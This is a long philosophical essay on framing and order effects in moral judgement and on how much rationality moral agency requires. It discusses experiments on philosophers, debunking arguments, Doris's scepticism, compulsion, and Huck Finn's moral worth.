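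McDonald and colleagues nevertheless conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. The size of their average effect gives this conclusion little support. Their better argument is that subtraction gives only a minimum for how many people change their verdicts. The two reviews also cover different evidence. Hers deals mainly with the order of cases, while almost half of the effects in theirs come from the original disease problem, which she excludes.

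Framing effects vary a good deal between studies. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* describes a trolley dilemma experiment with 1,040 participants, whose choices did not differ significantly between frames. An average effect of 0.22 is compatible with some frames having no influence and others having a strong one.

### Professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were no less susceptible to framing effects than other people with graduate degrees, which suggests that the effects do not result from inexperience with moral argument. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, using versions of the disease problem with 800 or 600 lives at stake. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky option when the wording mentioned deaths and 32 per cent when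 it mentioned lives saved, compared with 83 and 43 per cent in the other group. The philosophers' gap was slightly wider, but not significantly so.

The same participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a person diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one. In Push, the person pushes a man into its path. Many philosophers think that pushing the man is worse because it uses his death as a means, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect. This distinction is called the doctrine of double effect. Among all those who saw this pair, 45 per cent of those who judged Push first treated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 24 per cent of those who judged Switch first.

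Philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else. Those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they had a stable opinion about it before the experiment, did no better. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent gave both acts the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. These percentages include people who saw a version in which a trapdoor drops the man onto the track. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of all participants to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took almost twice as long as the rest, but their framing and order effects were no smaller. More thorough reflection might still correct such errors.

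The evidence that order affects the principles philosophers accept is weaker. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order of cases and 46 per cent after the other. In the 2015 study, the corresponding figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later study differed in several ways, so it doesn't refute the earlier one, but there is little reason to rely much on the original result.

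The findings about particular cases are harder to dismiss, and they are a problem for anyone who defends the use of intuitions in ethics by trusting only those of experts. However, they concern a few puzzle cases, and philosophers who judge runaway trolleys inconsistently may still be consistent in their judgements about fraud.

### Whether the frames are equivalent

Perhaps experts keep responding to frames because the frames convey different information. The psychologist David Mandel has proposed that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". If they do, the sure option could turn out better than stated under the first wording and worse than stated under the second, so it would be reasonable to prefer it only under the first.

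Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons for doubting that this explains their results. First, each participant judged two problems, one in each wording. If the wording conveyed a minimum, responses to the second problem should have shown the same pattern as responses to the first. Instead, they moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording, as if the first problem had anchored them. Second, experts on framing presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so the effect should have been smaller among them, but it wasn't. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other explanation might still make the responses rational. McDonald and colleagues add that critics have to show for each pair of frames that the two are not equivalent. They also argue that effects of truly equivalent frames remain evidence of unreliability.

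Some supposed frames seem to change the moral facts. In one study, participants read about a person, either "Jim" or "you", who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 53 per cent thought that Jim had an obligation to shoot, but only 19 per cent thought that they themselves would have one. Demaree-Cotton argues that this need not be an error, because people know more about their own motives, abilities and likely distress than about Jim's, and such facts can matter morally. Her explanation is less convincing for the philosophers in the same study, who showed the opposite pattern, with 9 per cent recognising an obligation for Jim and 36 per cent for themselves. If the extra knowledge justifies the difference, it is odd that it makes one group more willing to recognise an obligation and the other less. Still, a person could defend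 the distinction on principle, so this is a contested bias at most.

Order effects raise a different difficulty, because the order of two stories is irrelevant to the acts in them but may affect which relevant facts a reader notices. *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, a later article by Demaree-Cotton, uses this possibility to reject the test she proposed in 2014. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry before giving her a moral problem. The anger makes the problem seem important, so she thinks carefully about the victim's suffering and whether it is unjust, and concludes that the act is wrong. In a cheerful mood, she would have daydreamed and guessed that it was permissible. Her mood determined her verdict, but the verdict seems justified because she reached it by good reasoning.

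If she is right, critics of intuition have to show both that a frame changes people's verdicts and that the change comes from a bad way of forming beliefs. This demand seems reasonable for order effects. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may be more alert to the fact that diverting the trolley also kills someone. The defence is less plausible for the disease problem, because both wordings imply the same number of deaths and anyone can work it out by subtraction. If people think about the deaths only when the wording mentions them, they are ignoring something they have been told and consider important.

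### Whether the effects are too small to matter

Joshua May accepts that framing is a bad influence on moral belief but doubts that it is a large one. His *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019) defends moral knowledge against debunking arguments, which try to show that people lack justification for their moral beliefs because of where those beliefs come from. Demaree-Cotton describes his reply as a dilemma for anyone who offers such an argument. The influence they cite must be both substantial and defective in the way wishful thinking is, and May thinks an influence on a wide range of moral beliefs is unlikely to be both. He would count framing as substantial only if people regularly gave up or reversed their beliefs when the frame changed, and he thinks most do not.

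The cases researchers have tested are unusually hard, which supports him in one respect. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on people with strong attitudes or a personal stake in the question, and few people have settled views about runaway trolleys. Rachael's belief that racial discrimination is wrong would be much harder to shift by rewording a question, and Shafer-Landau says the same of his belief that torturing a child is wrong.

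An experiment with more ordinary cases supports the same conclusion. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, gave participants short stories, such as one about a man who puts a heavy box on a shelf above a colleague. The stories varied in whether he expected the shelf to break, whether it did, and which of these facts came last. Participants rated how much he should be punished on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 3.80 when he meant to cause harm and 0.89 when he did not. The order of the facts changed the average by less than 0.2 in the conditions where it had a significant effect. These figures are not precise, because the experiment had only 37 usable participants, nearly all of them young women. But intention affected the ratings many times more than order did. People who judge like this are susceptible to framing and still respond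 mainly to moral reasons, contrary to the third premise of the argument from bias.

Andow replies that counting changed verdicts leaves out part of the problem, because a frame can also affect how strongly a person holds a view. He imagines two people who both think it is wrong to claim benefits one has no legal right to, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. One holds the first view strongly and the second weakly, while the other holds the second strongly and the first weakly. They give the same yes-or-no answers but would probably design very different benefits systems. If a frame strengthened one intuition and weakened the other, it could change a person's final position without reversing either verdict.

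There is limited evidence that frames change the strength of a moral judgement without reversing it. Andow cites a 2012 experiment in which the order of cases moved the average response to a dilemma about a trapdoor from 3.24 to 2.12 on a six-point scale. Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, which suggests a change in strength, but the share of participants who thought the act wrong also rose from 52 to 80 per cent, so part of the movement came from people who switched sides. Each order had only 25 participants. Andow's point about the weighing of intuitions is sound, but researchers would need to follow individuals rather than averages to establish how often it matters.

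Small effects might also add up. Outside the laboratory, several frames may affect a judgement at once, such as the wording of a report, the case someone read just before it, and the order in which witnesses spoke. If each of three frames independently had a 20 per cent chance of determining the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry but knew of no research on how several frames interact. The frames may not be independent, and some may push in opposite directions. May adds that small influences of morally relevant factors can also accumulate. Researchers also don't know whether a 20 per cent average means that everyone is affected one time in five, or that a fifth of people are affected every time.

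McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute May's estimates, but they also think framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if his estimates were right. The 2021 review explains how this could be so. How much unreliability a person should tolerate depends on what is at stake, so it is not a scientific question. A one-in-five chance that another wording would have changed someone's mind hardly matters in a philosopher's puzzle, but it is alarming when a family is deciding whether to continue a patient's treatment and the doctor happens to have given them the death rate instead of the survival rate.

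This is a good answer to the claim that 80 per cent consistency is enough for justification in general. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that important beliefs may need to meet a higher standard, though she thinks Sinnott-Armstrong still has to argue for one. But the answer also limits his conclusion, because stakes and susceptibility to framing vary from case to case. His argument is most persuasive when a judgement is both difficult and important, as many medical and legal decisions are. In such cases, even an expert's unsupported intuition is too weak a basis for action. The evidence gives no comparable reason to doubt that torturing a child is wrong, since nobody has shown that rewording the question changes people's answers.

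## How much rationality moral agency requires

Someone who gives inconsistent answers to the disease problem can still be a moral agent if moral agency doesn't require perfect reasoning. But it must require some reasoning, because recognising moral reasons and acting on them requires beliefs and desires, and a creature that never drew any conclusion from its supposed beliefs would hardly count as having them. The minimum rationality for moral agency therefore depends partly on the minimum for agency of any kind.

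### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, rejects two extreme views of what it takes to have beliefs and desires. One requires an agent to do everything that, according to her beliefs, would help satisfy her desires. On the other, a person believes whatever she would affirm, even if it has no connection with anything else she thinks or does.

Cherniak tests both views against how we ordinarily predict what people will do. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to rescue the photograph. Holmes could predict this because he knew what his opponent wanted and believed. He would have had no reason to expect any particular action if beliefs placed no constraint on what people do. If having beliefs required perfect rationality, he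 would have had to conclude that his opponent had no beliefs, since the opponent was surely forgetful at times. Because such predictions often succeed, Cherniak concludes that the requirement lies between the two views. An agent must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that her beliefs and desires make appropriate. She must also avoid attempting too many inappropriate ones, because otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually count as having any belief we chose to attribute to it.

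A person likewise has to draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from her beliefs, but not all of them. Suppose a woman living below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she could never conclude that the dam will break, even with her life at stake, she could not act on those beliefs, and we would doubt that she had them. But many mathematicians would love to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory. Nobody takes their failure to find out as a sign that they don't accept the axioms. Cherniak adds that even trying to meet the ideal standard would be irrational, because a person with limited time usually has better things to do than check all her beliefs for consistency.

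The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what could justify setting the standard of rationality at any particular point below perfection. Cherniak answers that human psychology settles it. People find some inferences easier than others, and failing to make an easy one counts more heavily against having the belief. It also matters whether a person is thinking about the relevant beliefs or only has them stored in memory. If a man is thinking both that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet and that he is playing the trumpet, it would be very odd for him to be unable to conclude that his landlord will be angry. It would be less odd if he had both beliefs stored away and had never put them together. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences*, Cherniak points out that very little of this theory can be shown in advance to hold for all agents, as opposed to typical humans.

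Rachael, who rejects racial discrimination but lets a racial association decide whom she hires, easily meets the minimal standard. Her belief that race is irrelevant and her poor impression of Shauntel may never have come to mind together in a way that made the conflict obvious. Her lapse is no reason to deny that she believes race is irrelevant, as long as she acts on that belief often enough elsewhere, for example by objecting to a colleague's racist remark. There would be reason to deny it if she never acted on it. Cherniak also holds that a person ought to draw all the useful inferences that are feasible for her, which is more than she must do to have beliefs. Rachael could have noticed the conflict, so she is less rational than she ought to be, but she is still rational enough to be an agent.

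### The principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by considering how anyone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to work out what the speaker means and what he believes at the same time. If he utters a certain sentence whenever it rains, she can take it to mean that it is raining, but only if she assumes that he usually knows when it is. If his beliefs about the weather might be wildly false, the sentence could mean almost anything. So she has to assume that most of what the speaker believes is true and consistent. Davidson called this the principle of charity. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes him as insisting that charity is "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". Lander University (2005) reproduces a later statement of the principle, which says that to make sense of other people, we have to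 see them as much like ourselves in overall coherence and correctness.

Psychologists who study bias rely on charity as well. To conclude that someone has made a mistake in the Linda bank-teller problem, they have to assume that he understands the words "more probable", has read the description and is trying to answer. If they thought he was completely irrational, they would have no reason to treat his tick on the questionnaire as an answer. So no experiment of this kind could show that people are irrational about everything.

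Charity is compatible with a great deal of error, however, including systematic error. Cherniak complains that Davidson moves from requiring a large degree of consistency to requiring perfect consistency. Davidson doubted that we could clearly say what would convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a* at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences. The evidence on framing favours Cherniak, since experimenters have no trouble understanding participants who rank the same acts differently depending on whether they judge them separately or side by side.

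The principle of charity also does little to rule out error in moral beliefs in particular. A person could be right about the weather, her furniture and her friends' names, and still be intelligible while being badly wrong about morality. There is some limit, because an interpreter would have little reason to translate a word as "immoral" if a community applied it only to whistling. But moral errors as widespread as the historical acceptance of slavery fall within that limit. Charity is a reason to think that biased people have minds and understand moral words, but it does not show how well they judge.

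### Competence and performance

In L. Jonathan Cohen's *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a paper from 1981, the philosopher made a bolder claim than Davidson's. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics. A fluent speaker knows the grammar of her language, which is her competence, but she may still lose track of a long sentence or garble a short one when tired, which is a failure of performance. Cohen thought that the errors people make in reasoning experiments are never evidence of faulty competence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

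1. The correct standards of reasoning are the principles that best systematise people's intuitions about which inferences are good.
2. The best account of people's competence in reasoning systematises the same intuitions.
3. So people's competence cannot conflict with the correct standards.
4. So their errors must have another source, such as inattention, lack of education, or an experimenter who applied the wrong standard.

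One version of this argument appeals to reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting her general principles and particular judgements until they agree. In *Rationality and Reflective Equilibrium*, Stein (1994) finds the argument initially appealing but concludes that neither this version nor the general one proves that humans are rational.

The gambler's fallacy is a problem for Cohen's argument. After a run of heads, many people expect tails. Someone might also accept the general principle that a run of one result makes the other more likely. Her principle and her judgements would then agree, but she would still be wrong about coins. A defender of Cohen could require wider reflection that includes probability theory and what is known about coins. That gives the right standard, but it depends on discoveries that most reasoners have never heard of, so the standard is no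 longer guaranteed to match their competence. Stein's *Without Good Reason* seems right to conclude that whether humans are rational is an empirical question that conceptual argument alone can't settle.

Cohen's distinction is still useful as a hypothesis to test separately for each bias. If an error comes from inattention or unfamiliar material, people should do better when they are attentive or the material is familiar. Most students solve the Wason card task when it concerns the legal drinking age, and Batson's coin-tossers behaved fairly in front of a mirror. But asking philosophers to wait and think about alternative descriptions didn't reduce their framing effects. Those effects may come from something deeper than carelessness, though a short delay is a weak test.

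*In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) offers another defence. Borg thinks many participants sensibly answer a slightly different question from the one the experimenter intended. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Borg suggests that they hear "$1 more" as what they would pay for the bat after buying the ball, which would make 10 cents right. Her account of the Linda problem is more plausible. The experimenter describes Linda's activism at some length, so participants reasonably take him to imply that she is a feminist.

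One weakness in the explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle is that people often come to see their first answer as a mistake. If they had only interpreted the question differently, we would expect them to say so and stand by the answer. But Borg also criticises the common assumption that the mind has a fast, automatic system that is irrational and a slow, deliberate one that is rational. People add 15 and 5 almost instantly and get it right. When they are told that Maya didn't get sweets if she had ice cream, and that she had ice cream, they know at once that she got no sweets. So a quick, effortless judgement hasn't necessarily ignored the reasons for it. Rachael's fault was giving weight to race, which she could also have done after a week's deliberation.

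### Noticing reasons and acting on them

Moral agency requires more than minimal rationality. A dog that sits because she wants cheese acts on her desires, but few people think she can tell right from wrong. Philosophers disagree about how well a moral agent must be able to notice moral reasons and act on them.

Immanuel Kant set a high standard of rationality for moral agents. He thought that they govern themselves by reason, meaning that whatever they want, they can act on a principle because they recognise it as binding on everyone. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagines a man who claims that his lust is irresistible when he has the chance to satisfy it. Kant is sure that the man would control himself if he faced the gallows immediately afterwards. He then asks whether the man could refuse to give false evidence against an honest person if his ruler threatened to hang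 him for refusing. According to Kant, the man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he knows that he could because he knows that he ought to.

Kant's demanding standard requires the ability to do one's duty against any desire, even the desire to stay alive, but people don't always have to use that ability. Kant was pessimistic about how often they do. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that experience can never establish with certainty that someone acted purely from duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. He still considered people moral agents, even though he accepted that they often can't know why they acted.

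John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a lower standard in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the process that actually led to an act, such as deliberation or habit, responds to reasons. They divide responsiveness into receptivity (the ability to notice reasons) and reactivity (the ability to act on the reasons one notices). A strongly responsive process would always notice and follow sufficient reasons. Requiring this would be too strict, because no one who knowingly did wrong would then be responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza defend moderate reasons-responsiveness, which requires a good deal of receptivity and very little reactivity. The person must notice reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern. Someone who saw a £1,000 fine as a reason not to park on the pavement, but did not see a £2,000 fine as one, would fail this test. The reactivity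 requirement is met if, in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the person to act differently because she had a sufficient reason to.

Fischer and Ravizza defend this imbalance by arguing that a process able to react to one reason can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects with the example of a man whose agoraphobia keeps him from attending his daughter's wedding next door. The man would leave the house if it were on fire, but that hardly shows he could leave it for the wedding. Kant's gallows example has a similar problem, since a man who would restrain himself out of fear of death might be unable to do so out of respect for someone else. Moral agency seems to require at least some ability to act on moral reasons, not just on threats.

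Rachael clearly has some general ability of this kind. Whether she meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard in hiring Katie depends on how we describe the process behind her choice. If we describe it as comparing two applicants, it responds to many good reasons, because she would presumably have rejected Katie if Katie had been unqualified. If we describe it as relying on a racial association, it may not respond to considerations of equality at all. Fischer and Ravizza have no general method for choosing between such descriptions, so their standard is hard to apply to bias.

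Rachael's reliance on instinct doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* discusses a case by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, forgets the bourbon and drives past the shop. He didn't decide to break his promise, but it seems appropriate for him to apologise. On one leading model, the mind continually ranks things by how valuable it would be to attend to them, and learning keeps those rankings roughly in line with the person's goals. If so, even a lapse of attention comes from a process that usually responds to reasons. Rachael's instincts about applicants may be similar, accurate in most respects but distorted by race.

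### Doris's sceptical argument

John Doris's argument in *Talking to Our Selves* turns on how rarely anyone can rule out defeaters, the decisive causes that a person would reject as justifications. It has four steps:

1. If a defeater caused an act, the person did not exercise agency in that act.
2. For most acts, we cannot rule out that a defeater caused them.
3. We are justified in ascribing agency in an act only if we can rule out defeaters.
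4. So we are rarely justified in ascribing agency.

This resembles the traditional argument that nobody knows they are awake, because they can't rule out that they are dreaming. But Doris cites experiments that are supposed to make the sceptical possibility realistic. How worrying the argument is depends on how large the effects are and whether other researchers can reproduce them.

The picture of eyes comes from an experiment that Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts published in 2006. Members of a university department in Newcastle paid for tea, coffee and milk by putting money in an honesty box. For ten weeks, the price notice carried a picture that alternated between eyes and flowers. People paid 2.76 times as much, relative to the amount of milk consumed, in the weeks with eyes. The effect is large, but it comes from one coffee room and ten weekly totals. In 2017, Stefanie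 Northover and colleagues combined the later research in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that images of eyes make people more generous. But a 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues, which dealt with antisocial behaviour such as littering, found that the risk of such behaviour was 35 per cent lower when eyes were present.

Doris had used a more striking result in his earlier book *Lack of Character* (2002). In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin-return slot of some public telephones but not others. As each caller left, a woman working with the experimenters dropped a folder of papers nearby. Fourteen of the 16 people who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not. Nobody would give finding a dime as their reason for helping a stranger, so the coin looks like a defeater. But when Gregory Blevins and Terrance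 Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974, they found no connection between finding a dime and helping. Levin and Isen reported a similar effect in 1975 on whether people posted a lost letter, but James Weyant and Russell Clark failed to reproduce it in 1977.

Doris's argument doesn't depend on any single experiment, but it does depend on how often irrelevant causes are decisive. If the original dime figures were accurate, and the coin made nobody less helpful, it was decisive for about 95 per cent of the people who found it and helped. By contrast, a moral framing effect of average size, after correction for publication bias, raises approval of an option from about 46 to 54 per cent. If the frame makes nobody less likely to approve, it is decisive for 8 of every 54 people who approve, or about 15 per cent. That is only a minimum, but it gives no reason to think that the frame is usually decisive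 when someone approves.

The third step of the argument requires us to rule out defeaters, so whether a 15 per cent chance is too high depends on what ruling them out means. If it means being certain that there are none, we would know very little about anything. If it means showing that they are unlikely, we can often do that, unless many small influences act together.

Doris's definition of a defeater is also open to question. Batson's participants would not have mentioned the mirror as a reason for giving the other person the better task, but it was decisive for many of them, so it counts as a defeater. Yet it led them to do what they already thought was right. The natural explanation is that the mirror drew their attention to themselves and their own standards, which they then acted on. The eyes over the coffee, if they work at all, may similarly remind someone that she ought to pay for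 what she drinks. It would be strange to deny that she exercised agency just because something reminded her of a good reason. Doris's test works better for causes that replace moral reasons, as race did for Rachael.

### Capacities and circumstances

A person who acts because of a defeater may have a capacity that she only failed to use, like a pianist who plays a wrong note. To tell whether she lacks the capacity or failed to use it, we have to look at what she does on other occasions, especially when the distraction or temptation is absent.

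Vargas proposes a more radical view in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks a person's ability to respond to moral reasons depends partly on her surroundings, whereas philosophers often treat it as a fixed trait. On a quiet afternoon, a nurse may be able to notice that a patient is frightened, but not at night with two alarms sounding. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether she can respond to moral reasons without saying where and when. Similarly, we could say that Rachael is well able to treat applicants equally when their names are hidden but less able when she knows their race.

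If we describe circumstances too precisely, then on this view no failure would count as a failure to use a capacity. Rachael failed in exactly the circumstances she was in, so we could conclude that she lacked the capacity there, and we could say the same of anyone else who failed. The description has to be general enough to cover both successes and failures, such as "choosing between named applicants". Vargas bases the choice of description on the purpose of holding people responsible, which he takes to be making them better at recognising and responding to moral considerations. That rules out descriptions so narrow that they would excuse everybody, although it leaves a good deal to judgement.

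Showing that one irrelevant factor has little effect on moral judgements doesn't show that good reasons account for them, since other irrelevant factors might. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), May therefore argues directly that reasoning has a large part in moral judgement. He counts any inference from one belief to another as reasoning, whether or not the person is aware of it. People's verdicts vary with what an agent intended, what happened as a result, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. To take these into account, people have to make inferences about other minds and about causes, often very quickly. The large effect of intention on punishment in Leloup, Meert and Samson's experiment fits this account.

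May also thinks that people's self-deception reveals some concern for morality. Batson's coin-tossers, for example, would have had no need for the coin if they hadn't cared about fairness. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that moral beliefs don't affect behavior, because the wish to appear fair, at least to themselves, influenced what these people did. It gives less reason to think that they behave well, since a person who reasons in order to excuse herself uses her sensitivity to moral reasons to avoid acting on them.

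A sceptic could say that inference of this kind isn't enough for moral knowledge, since people can draw valid conclusions from prejudiced premises. May's evidence doesn't exclude that possibility. But it does show that moral considerations regularly and substantially affect people's judgments, which matters more for agency because receptivity requires it. The evidence for reactivity is weaker, because most of the experiments ask people to judge someone else's conduct and don't test their own.

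### Agency through conversation

Doris doesn't accept his own sceptical conclusion. He thinks it follows only if agency consists in accurate conscious reflection on why one acts, a view he calls reflectivism. He proposes instead that people exercise agency when their conduct expresses their values, and that talking to one another is the main way they find out how to express them.

On this account, explanations matter even when they are false. Suppose a woman pays for her coffee because of the picture of eyes, and a colleague remarks on how reliably she pays. She says she believes in being honest about small things. That may not be why she has paid so far. But saying it gives her and her colleague a standard to judge her by, and she may keep paying after someone takes the picture down, making her explanation more accurate by acting on it.

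Other people can also catch errors that a person reasoning alone would miss. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract version of the Wason task to college students in 1998. Only 9 per cent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. Some groups found the answer although no member had started with it, so they weren't just copying their cleverest member. But moral questions usually lack the demonstrably correct answer that the Wason task has, so a moral discussion may have no comparable way of showing who is right.

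Exchange with others can also make matters worse. If Rachael's colleagues share her racial associations, they will probably find her choice of Katie natural and help her justify it. On Doris's account, the group must include people willing and able to object. Such a colleague might ask Rachael what Shauntel lacked, and Rachael might discover that she has no answer. Her ability to live by her values would then, on Doris's view, be partly her own and partly due to the people around her. This fits Vargas's claim that capacities depend on circumstances. A biased person among biased colleagues may therefore have less agency than an equally biased person elsewhere.

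### A judge and a compulsion

Irrelevant factors can affect serious decisions by people with long training. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after granting asylum in the previous case. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, since judges seem to expect deserving and undeserving cases to alternate more often than they do. They estimate that the order of cases reversed about 2 per cent of decisions.

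A judge who makes this mistake is a moral agent by every standard considered here. She has far more than minimal rationality. She notices reasons for and against granting asylum, and in the great majority of cases the order in which she hears them doesn't affect her decision. If someone showed her the pattern, she would presumably agree that it was a fault. Doris could still say that, for any particular rejection, we can't rule out that the previous case was decisive. But a 2 per cent chance that it was is a poor reason to doubt that the judge is exercising agency, though it may be an excellent reason for the applicant to want a second hearing, because a wrong decision has such serious consequences.

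The judge's problem is one of receptivity, because she doesn't notice that the last case is affecting her view of this one. Some people have nearly the opposite problem. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, might have promised to collect his daughter from school. He knows his hands are clean and that she is waiting, and he thinks he ought to leave, but he goes on washing for another hour.

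Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, contrast two accounts of such cases. Claire Gillan regards compulsions as habits that a stimulus triggers directly, without any higher goal. If she is right, the man may not be acting as an agent in a strong sense while he washes. Robert Noggle points out that compulsions usually make sense given the fears that go with them. For example, people who fear contamination wash, and people who fear a disaster from an unlocked door check the door. He thinks the fears involve something close to belief, in which case the man is acting for a reason, though one he would reject when calm.

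On either account, the man can notice moral reasons but has trouble acting on them. He would probably count as responsive under Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, because he might well stop if the house caught fire. Like Mele's agoraphobic, he makes that standard seem too low. The test should be whether knowing that his daughter is waiting could get him to stop, and in this state it may not be enough.

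Research on addiction suggests some caution before calling any urge irresistible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with addictions avoid drugs when a police officer is standing next to them and often turn them down for fairly modest rewards. When researchers ask them to rate the strength of their cravings, they almost never choose the top of the scale. Yet many sincerely try to stop and repeatedly fail, which is hard to explain if they have full control. Chandra Sripada suggests that their difficulty lies in distorted impressions, such as how much relief the drug will bring or how badly they will cope without it. They sometimes recognise and correct these impressions, but not reliably.

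If Sripada is right, the thinking of a person with an addiction is distorted, like Rachael's impression of Shauntel. Bias and compulsion would then differ partly in degree, depending on how often the person corrects the distortion. Obsessive-compulsive disorder may work differently from addiction, so this account may not apply to the man at the sink. But the account still counts against the rule that bias leaves agency intact and compulsion destroys it.

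Murphy and Washington avoid such a rule by distinguishing excuses from exemptions. An excuse applies when someone who is generally a moral agent acts in conditions that make it unfair to hold her to the usual demands, such as ignorance or duress. An exemption applies when someone lacks the psychological capacities of an agent, as a small child does. Mental disorders don't fit neatly into either category, because their effects can be partial, temporary or limited to one area of life. Murphy and Washington therefore deny that a diagnosis is enough to show that someone lacks agency, though they allow that the most severe psychoses may exempt a person altogether.

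The man at the sink probably has an excuse if he really couldn't stop, but nothing in the story suggests an exemption, because he understood his promise and can respond to moral reasons in most of his life. Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna, whose work Murphy and Washington discuss, argue that someone with such an excuse keeps some of her original obligations. In their example, anxiety overwhelms Jane and she says something cruel to a co-worker. She ought to apologise once she regains control. Similarly, the man should ring the school as soon as he can, and arrange for somebody else to collect his daughter if he expects the same thing to happen tomorrow.

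## Praise and blame when a bias is at work

A moral agent can do the right thing without deserving praise for it. In one of Kant's examples, a grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He treats his customers as he should, but his act has little or no moral worth because he doesn't do it for the sake of fairness. Since bias can affect why people act, it could reduce the credit they deserve for acting rightly as well as the blame they deserve for acting wrongly.

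### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy called Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards slaves as property, and it has never occurred to him to disagree. He thinks that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done Huck no harm. He looks for an excuse not to report Jim, finds none, and decides to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he can't bring himself to do it. He concludes that he is too weak to be good and might as well give up trying.

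Jonathan Bennett made the case famous among philosophers in a 1974 article, "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn". He describes it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He sees the opposite outcome in Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, whose bad principles overcame whatever sympathy he felt for his victims. Bennett concludes that people should sometimes correct their principles in the light of their sympathies. Readers disagree about whether he thinks Huck deserves credit. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) attributes to Bennett the view that Huck's conduct is praiseworthy. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks that Huck, as Bennett describes him, is merely squeamish, a racist boy who does something good by accident.

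Unlike Rachael, whose biased instincts conflict with her sound principles, Huck has instincts that are better than his racist principles. Arpaly draws a similar contrast with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when they see someone of another race.

On Arpaly's reading, Huck's reluctance is more than squeamishness. He spends his days talking to Jim, who shares his language, ignorance and superstitions. He starts treating Jim as a friend and, to his surprise, apologises to him. Huck never concludes that Jim is a person equal to him, but he keeps noticing things that show it, and these make him unwilling to hand Jim over. Helping Jim is also right because Jim is a person, so Huck acts for the right reason, even though he doesn't know that it is the right reason or that he is acting on it.

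On Arpaly's account of moral worth, a person deserves praise for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right, and she deserves more praise the stronger the moral concern that led her to do it. By moral concern, Arpaly means concern for what actually matters morally, which may differ from what the person believes matters. A sincere wish to do right is therefore not enough. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. He does the right thing, but for a morally irrelevant reason, so he deserves no credit.

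Arpaly defended this account at greater length in her book *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews counts it as an advantage that she can explain why Huck is praiseworthy without first settling which theory of moral evaluation is correct. On her account, much of the evidence about bias doesn't undermine moral worth, because moral worth doesn't require people to reason well or to know why they act.

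### Whether Huck was just lucky

One objection is that Huck didn't know what made his act right, so his feelings led him to it only by luck. The philosopher James Montmarquet argues that Huck isn't praiseworthy because he lacks the belief that he ought to help Jim. Huck may not be to blame for lacking it, but that doesn't mean he deserves praise. His feelings might also have led him to protect a charming murderer if he had shared the raft with one.

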